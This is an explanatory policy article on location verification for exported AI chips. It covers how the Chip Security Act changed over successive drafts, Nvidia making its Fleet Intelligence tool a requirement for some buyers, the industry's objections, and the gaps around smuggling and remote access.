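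Critics reply that any mandated function makes chips less secure. Nvidia's August post mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in widely used processors. Those flaws were accidental. They show how much damage a hardware weakness can do, but not that a location check would create one.

The better, more general argument is that if every exported chip has to run the same code and answer outside messages, attackers have another target, and a single mistake would affect all of the chips at once. Even a read-only agent needs careful setup. By default, Fleet Intelligence accepts local connections only from a machine's administrators, but NVIDIA explains in its usage guide how customers can open that interface to a network over unencrypted HTTP. The best reply is that a timed check can reuse the signing functions already in recent chips and doesn't need to accept commands that change how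 a chip works. Outside experts would have to test whether a particular design worked that way.

Critics also fear that a location check would be the first step toward something more invasive. There is some evidence for this. Nvidia's tool went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year, and the Chip Security Act as introduced would have required the government to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. But so far, the tool has become compulsory for more people without gaining new powers over a chip. Congress could address the fear by requiring location reports and prohibiting remote shutdown in the same law. A later Congress could repeal the prohibition, but chips built without a shutdown function would need new firmware before anyone could shut them down remotely.

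The last objection is that location checks will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. China's campaign against the H20 partly supports this, since officials cited US tracking proposals when they summoned Nvidia. But they discouraged companies from buying the chip without showing that it had a tracking function, which suggests that dropping the proposals would not have changed Beijing's position. Many Chinese buyers have also obtained Nvidia's chips illegally. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which is hard to explain if fear of American tracking was keeping customers away.

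The requirement on neoclouds will be the first real test of whether location verification drives away buyers outside China. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, so there are no relevant sales figures yet.

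## How did an optional tool become a requirement for some buyers?

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence a requirement for some of its customers on November 30, 2026, three days before senators questioned Jensen Huang about the company's compliance with export controls. By then Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The bill originally called for location verification, but later versions would accept other evidence that a chip has not gone to China. As of December 5, no US law requires anyone to run Fleet Intelligence.

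### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before a company could export them or transfer them within a foreign country. It did not specify a verification method. License holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

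The bill's second stage would have given Commerce a year to study further mechanisms with the Defense Department, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to modify illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them within another two years.

A draft rewrite of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, roughly doubled the first deadline, to one year. It also loosened the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a security mechanism, so that they only had to be "secured by" one, and listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms. The draft also appears to have removed workload checks and the modification of illegally acquired chips from the study.

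The same draft stated that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that restricts a chip based on its location) or a hardware-based location check. This partly addressed the fear that location checks would lead to remote shutdown, but the clause did not forbid a kill switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the bill's main clauses and criticizes the delays. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but readers can compare the quoted clauses with earlier texts, including a U.S. House amendment of August 2025.

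| Text | Deadline for the first requirement | What the mechanism has to do |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | "Implement location verification" |
| U.S. House draft, July 2025 | One year | The same, though audits and certifications count |
| U.S. House amendment, August 2025 | One year | "Permits location verification" |
| Committee version, March 2026, quoted by Rehman | One year | "Enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |

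Under the March wording, an exporter would need a way to verify that a chip had not gone to China, but would not necessarily have to establish where it was. That is close to the narrower check that IAPS considered ready for use in 2024. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable," which gives Commerce more room to accept an imperfect method.

The second stage also became slower and weaker. The study is now due two years after enactment instead of one, and Commerce "may" then require stronger mechanisms, where the original bill said it "shall." Rehman calculates that these mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

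The March version is stricter about reporting, though. The original bill required a report when a license holder learned that something was wrong. The bill now requires one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, which would make it harder for smugglers to avoid detection by never switching a chip on. To allow for ordinary faults, the bill gives companies a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting.

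Both versions let Commerce record where each exported chip is and who uses it, but neither requires this. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

### What Nvidia would have to do

Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, so the cost to Nvidia depends heavily on rules not yet written. The July 2025 draft describes the options most fully. The March version kept the draft's wording on audits and still allowed company certifications and ping-based checks.

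Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site would require the least new technology. Nvidia already visits some customers after shipment, so it would mainly need more inspectors and better records. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a buyer who knew the schedule could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The Super Micro indictment alleges a similar evasion, in which replicas stood in for the missing servers.

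Certification would require very little of Nvidia for most of its sales. Under the July draft, the certifying company must have its headquarters in the United States, or be a subsidiary of a company that does, and must keep continuous and secure control of the chips. An American cloud company running its own data center in Malaysia would meet these conditions. Nvidia gives up control of a chip when it sells it, so it could not certify the chips of a Malaysian-owned neocloud, and neither could the neocloud.

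A ping-based check would require the most engineering. The draft describes location verification through a "trusted, landmark server" using secure software or firmware. Nvidia would have to make its chips sign timed challenges reliably at scale, and someone would have to run the servers. CSET would give that job to a certified third party. Fleet Intelligence already has the cryptographic identity check, but Nvidia has not documented the timing.

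The draft's last option is any other mechanism that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence." Nvidia could argue that Fleet Intelligence qualifies. If Commerce agreed without asking for timed replies, the law could rely on locations that customers typed in themselves.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the work to require about ten full-time employees at BIS. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost at $12 million through 2031. CBO also found that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant mandate, but that finding covers only requests for information from companies that do not need a license. CBO does not count a condition on an export license as a mandate, so it did not estimate what audits or tracking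 would cost Nvidia.

CBO also expects the bill to lead the government to deny more export licenses. The bill's sponsors predict the reverse, since the Senate bill says that security mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments to US partners. Both predictions could be right for different buyers.

### The committee vote and the industry's objections

The committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the result as 42–0, while Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon. The 42–0 count is more likely to be the final result, because a voice vote does not produce a count. House committees often take a voice vote first and hold the recorded vote later in the day, which may explain the difference.

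John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the bill would advance the administration's AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). But the version that the Foreign Affairs Committee had just approved allowed location verification without requiring it. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback, but he did not say which changes came from companies. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible.

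The industry had given feedback, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, still opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." "New" and "untested" fairly describe ping-based checks, which nobody has yet used to enforce export controls, but not audits, which Nvidia was already carrying out. "Infeasible" is harder to defend even for pings, because an early version of the timed check has worked on an H100 and CSET later judged the method feasible.

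Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, said in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

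Foster is a sponsor describing a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence of what Nvidia promised. It is also unclear which measures the representatives had in mind. They may have agreed only that Nvidia could comply with a bill that accepts audits, which is fairly easy and very different from timing signed replies from every exported chip. Still, his account fits the timing method that an Nvidia official had described to Reuters a year earlier.

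Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia was not adopting such measures voluntarily. Newsroom America also reports that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate and to pass a license check before connecting. That would go well beyond reporting a location, because a chip without a license could not be used normally. People who see location checks as a first step toward control over chips can now cite a specific proposal.

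### Into the defense bill

Few export-control bills pass Congress on their own, so supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A June 2026 House amendment, drafted for Huizenga, kept the one-year deadline and the wording about diversion.

In July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their version of the NDAA, according to a news report republished by Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over other chip exports. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Much of the technology industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not publicly taken a position. The House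 passed its own NDAA on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

Pressure on Nvidia increased in November, when Huang resigned as chief executive and returned 11 days later, which drew more attention to the company's compliance with export controls. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

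On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the three bills had changed only slightly (*الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, 2026).

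As of December 5, 2026, congressional negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House often asks for changes at this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to keep another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the NDAA. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

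Faisal describes that requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring." The second option would suit Nvidia because Fleet Intelligence already produces signed inventory reports. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to," and an inventory based on customers' own entries would not do that.

Huang had also said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but by the time of the Senate hearing on December 3, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

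### Nvidia's own requirement

In May 2026, Nvidia was still promoting Fleet Intelligence as a monitoring tool. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the product, which it now described as a tool for export compliance. Nvidia would also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. The company said it would create a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers, Martin reports.

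Nvidia said the service was already monitoring more than 100,000 data center GPUs, a small number compared with the trade it is meant to police. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more GPUs than that.

Nvidia has left most of the practical details unspecified:

- **Deadline.** It has not said when neoclouds must install the software, or whether the requirement covers chips they already own.
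- **Penalties.** It could refuse to sell more chips to a company that does not comply, but it has not said that it would.
- **Access to the data.** Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits, but it is unclear whether BIS would receive the data automatically, request it from Nvidia or get reports from the customer.
- **Older chips.** Nvidia has not said what owners of Hopper GPUs, which the service monitors without attestation, must do to prove which chips they have.

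The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would require that BIS be told about chips that failed a check, but it would not necessarily give the bureau access to the rest of Nvidia's data.

The requirement might have caught some of the known smuggling cases but not others. It would probably have applied to Megaspeed, and regular reports could have shown much sooner whether the missing GPUs were still running at its sites. It would have missed Alan Hao Hsu's purchases, because he bought the chips inside the United States through what looked like a domestic sale. The Super Micro case is less clear. The buyer was in Southeast Asia but bought its servers from Super Micro, so Nvidia would have needed a way to enforce its condition on another company's customer.

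Some buyers may welcome the software if it helps them get licenses. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the American server company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would implement it if that helped customers get approval. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act similarly suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced security mechanisms. So far, Rudometkin's customers face more paperwork, and it is unclear whether licensing officials will view installing Nvidia's tool favorably.

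### Chips that stay where they should

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. The chip would respond quickly to a nearby landmark server and pass an on-site audit because it would be at its declared location.

BIS addressed this in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. The bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries, Martin reports. The rule created the new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and الاقتصادية describes it as a first step toward keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced models.

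Nvidia said it would implement the rule worldwide and urged Congress to authorize the rule by statute. Explicit authority would help BIS if a company challenged the rule in court, because export controls traditionally apply to goods and technology that move between countries, and a rented chip does not move. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access, so the NDAA may provide some of that authority.

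Rudometkin warned that the rule could end up "vilifying an entire region," and said customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Those checks will be central to enforcing the rule, because BIS needs to know who is renting the chips. A Chinese AI company could rent through an intermediary in another country, much as smugglers have bought through shell companies, and a ping to the data center would not reveal the real customer.
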